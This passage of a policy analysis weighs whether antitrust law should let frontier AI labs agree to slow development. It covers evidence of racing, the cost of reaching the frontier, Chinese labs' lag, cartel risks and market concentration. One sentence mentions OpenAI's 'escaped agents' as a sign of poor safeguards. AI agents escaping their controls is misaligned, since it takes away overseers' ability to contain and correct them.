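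Antitrust officials have been skeptical but have taken few firm positions. On September 15, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Two days later, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition in AI reduces risk, while a senior US official said enforcers needed to know more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In October, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

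None of this is formal guidance, and neither US agency appears to have issued any on slowdown agreements. In December 2024 they withdrew their last general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update.

Sharing safety work is legally easier than limiting development. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behavior and published the results, without restricting either company's sales. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a second Lawfare article points out that even the possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies. The article suggests that Congress could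 create a safe harbor or copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned agreement. The labs would have to describe their plan in detail, and officials could ask for the figures behind it.

### The argument for allowing a slowdown

The argument for letting labs agree to slow down has five premises:

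- The labs are racing.
- The race weakens safety.
- The agreement includes everyone able to reach the frontier.
- Everyone else is far enough behind.
- The agreement would not serve as a cartel.

Each premise depends on facts that someone would have to measure, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Racing and its effect on safety

Labs are racing if each moves faster because its rivals do. The best way to check would be to compare how long a lab spends on safety testing when a rival is about to release a model and when none is. Labs do not publish enough about their testing for outsiders to make this comparison.

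The main evidence is what insiders say. The July statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They know how their companies make decisions, but they may benefit from the government help they requested. OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a lab can stop alone, though a short pause is much easier than holding back for a year.

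It is harder to show that the race weakens safety. OpenAI's escaped agents revealed poor safeguards at a leading lab, but not that competition caused them. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. The last would be especially useful if every lab reported it regularly, because outsiders could see whether the share for safety fell when a rival pulled ahead, which a snapshot from one lab cannot show.

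Competition may also improve safety, as the EU's antitrust chief suggested. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety, which he called a "race to the top". Customers who value reliability might reward this. But strict enforcement also costs money, since Anthropic earns some revenue from customers who break its rules. Without figures from other labs, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

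### Who could reach the frontier

A slowdown works only if every capable developer joins. Epoch AI's estimates give a first list of these developers, but the five it studied used less than two-fifths of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The lawsuit names four of those five and omits Meta, although Meta's lab probably had more compute than SpaceXAI's. Amodei's plan does not address Chinese developers until the final step, when governments negotiate.

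The cost of reaching the frontier determines how long the list should be, but people can easily misread that cost. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many people read it as the whole cost after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

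Based on IBM's disclosures, the final training run was a fifth of the cost of its Granite 3.0 8B model, which suggests how much a figure for the final run alone can leave out. At the same ratio, V3 would have cost about $28 million in total. The true figure could be much higher, because Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments instead of final training runs.

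An official who mistook $5.6 million for the full cost of reaching the frontier would conclude that hundreds of companies could get there and that no agreement could include them all. But ignoring the figure would also be a mistake, because an official who looked only for companies with billions of dollars or enormous training runs could have missed an important rival. DeepSeek's final training run was cheap, and even if its chips had run at their full rated speed, it would have used only about a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the American safety laws.

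Including everyone also creates a legal problem. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies would normally not challenge a research collaboration if at least three independent rivals could still do similar research. An agreement that included everyone able to reach the frontier would leave no such rivals. Adding more labs to a slowdown agreement makes it more effective but also reduces competition further.

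### How far behind the others are

Outsiders' lag behind the leading labs limits how long an agreement to slow down can delay a dangerous capability. Suppose the leading labs would reach the capability in 12 months and outsiders would reach it in 19. If only the leading labs slow down, outsiders still reach it in month 19, so even the strictest agreement delays it by at most seven months.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research "even an extra year or two". With an average lead of seven months, an agreement among American labs could not provide that much time unless Chinese developers also slowed.

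That estimate compares released models, and labs often have better ones in-house. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it in March 2023. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public products in February 2023 would have been half a year out of date.

Secrecy can make the measured gap between American and Chinese labs too large or too small. If American labs wait six months longer than Chinese labs to release finished models, a seven-month gap between releases means a 13-month gap between finished models. If Chinese labs wait three months longer, the gap between finished models is four months. An official who overestimated the gap might approve a year-long slowdown that let developers outside the agreement take the lead, while one who underestimated it might reject an agreement that would have given researchers a year to fix serious problems.

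The reasons for China's progress matter as much as the size of the gap. Observers credit skilled Chinese researchers, chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled in or made at home, and distillation of American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. These explanations lead to different predictions:

- If talent is the main cause, Chinese developers would keep improving at their own pace and could overtake labs that had slowed down.
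- If chips are the main cause, the supply of chips would limit how far they could go. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute through official sales at the end of 2025, which would make overtaking difficult.
- If distillation is the main cause, slowing the American labs would also slow their followers, who would have no stronger model to copy. The agreement could then buy much more than seven months.

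All three probably contribute, and no public measurement separates their effects well. A count of chips doesn't measure researchers' skill, and companies that distill models against the owner's terms have good reason to hide it. Crediting everything to distillation would make an official too confident that followers will slow down, and ignoring it would lead the official to underestimate what American labs can achieve by slowing down together.

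### Whether the agreement would be a cartel

A cartel raises prices or protects its members from competition. To detect one, an authority would compare prices, profit margins and new releases with what they would have been without the agreement. Anthropic is the only leading lab that publishes its own accounts. Prices for a given quality of model were already falling quickly, so a cartel could slow the decline without raising any price.

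Critics suspect that the labs want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the proposed antitrust exemption "a ruse" on its title page. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The leader would stay ahead if every lab slowed equally.

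Amodei answered this in August, in a post archived by The Code. Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models and leave other developers free to catch up, which he said would hurt the leading labs' business. This would make the agreement much less like a cartel. If rivals caught up, customers would have more good models to choose from, and the study of consumer subscriptions by Egan and colleagues suggests that this would keep prices low. But those developers would also restrict how long the slowdown could last, because once they reached the leaders, the labs would have to bring them into the agreement or give up the limit.

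Checking compliance creates a similar conflict. Enforcers worry when competitors exchange internal figures, because cartel members can use them to catch anyone who cheats. Labs that agree to slow down would also need a way to catch cheating. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Independent evaluators could reduce this problem by seeing each lab's figures and announcing only whether the lab had kept within the limit.

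An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only dangerous capabilities, ended on a fixed date, let new developers join on equal terms, and did not address prices or customers. OpenAI's proposal is too vague to assess on these points.

### Whether fewer labs would be safer

People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether concentration helps. One argument for it is that small groups keep agreements more easily. If each lab has a 95% chance of complying for a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all of them comply is about 86% for three labs and about 60% for ten. Regulators can also watch three companies more closely than thirty, and a company with a secure lead can spend longer on testing.

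This argument has some theoretical support. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams that could each finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. They found that a disaster could become more likely if there were more teams, or if teams knew more about one another's progress. The second finding is a reason for caution about publishing perplexity scores. But the model assumes that the first team to finish gains an overwhelming advantage, so it fits less well if several labs can share the market for years.

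The argument against concentration is that it would give a few companies great power over the economy and over safety. Altman and Brockman accept part of this argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Rivals also check one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. If only one lab remained, outsiders would have no comparable model to test against when judging whether a safety method worked badly, and unhappy researchers would have nowhere else to work at the frontier. A government would also find it harder to punish a company it could not replace.

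Both arguments are strong. Having fewer labs probably makes a reckless race less likely, while having more makes it harder for one company to abuse its position or hide a mistake. An agreement among independent labs could in principle reduce the risk of a race without a merger, which is the best reason to consider one. It would not be worthwhile if the labs also stopped criticizing one another or used it to keep newcomers out.

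Errors in measuring concentration could mislead officials about both dangers. The HHI for compute was about 2,220 for the five leading developers and about 325 for all AI compute in use. An official who relied on the lower figure would think that dozens of companies were competing, and might conclude that a slowdown agreement could not work and that competition would prevent any abuse of power. An official who relied on the higher figure might conclude that an agreement among the five would be enough, and grant them an exemption even though they could not stop outsiders from reaching the frontier and could still weaken competition among themselves.
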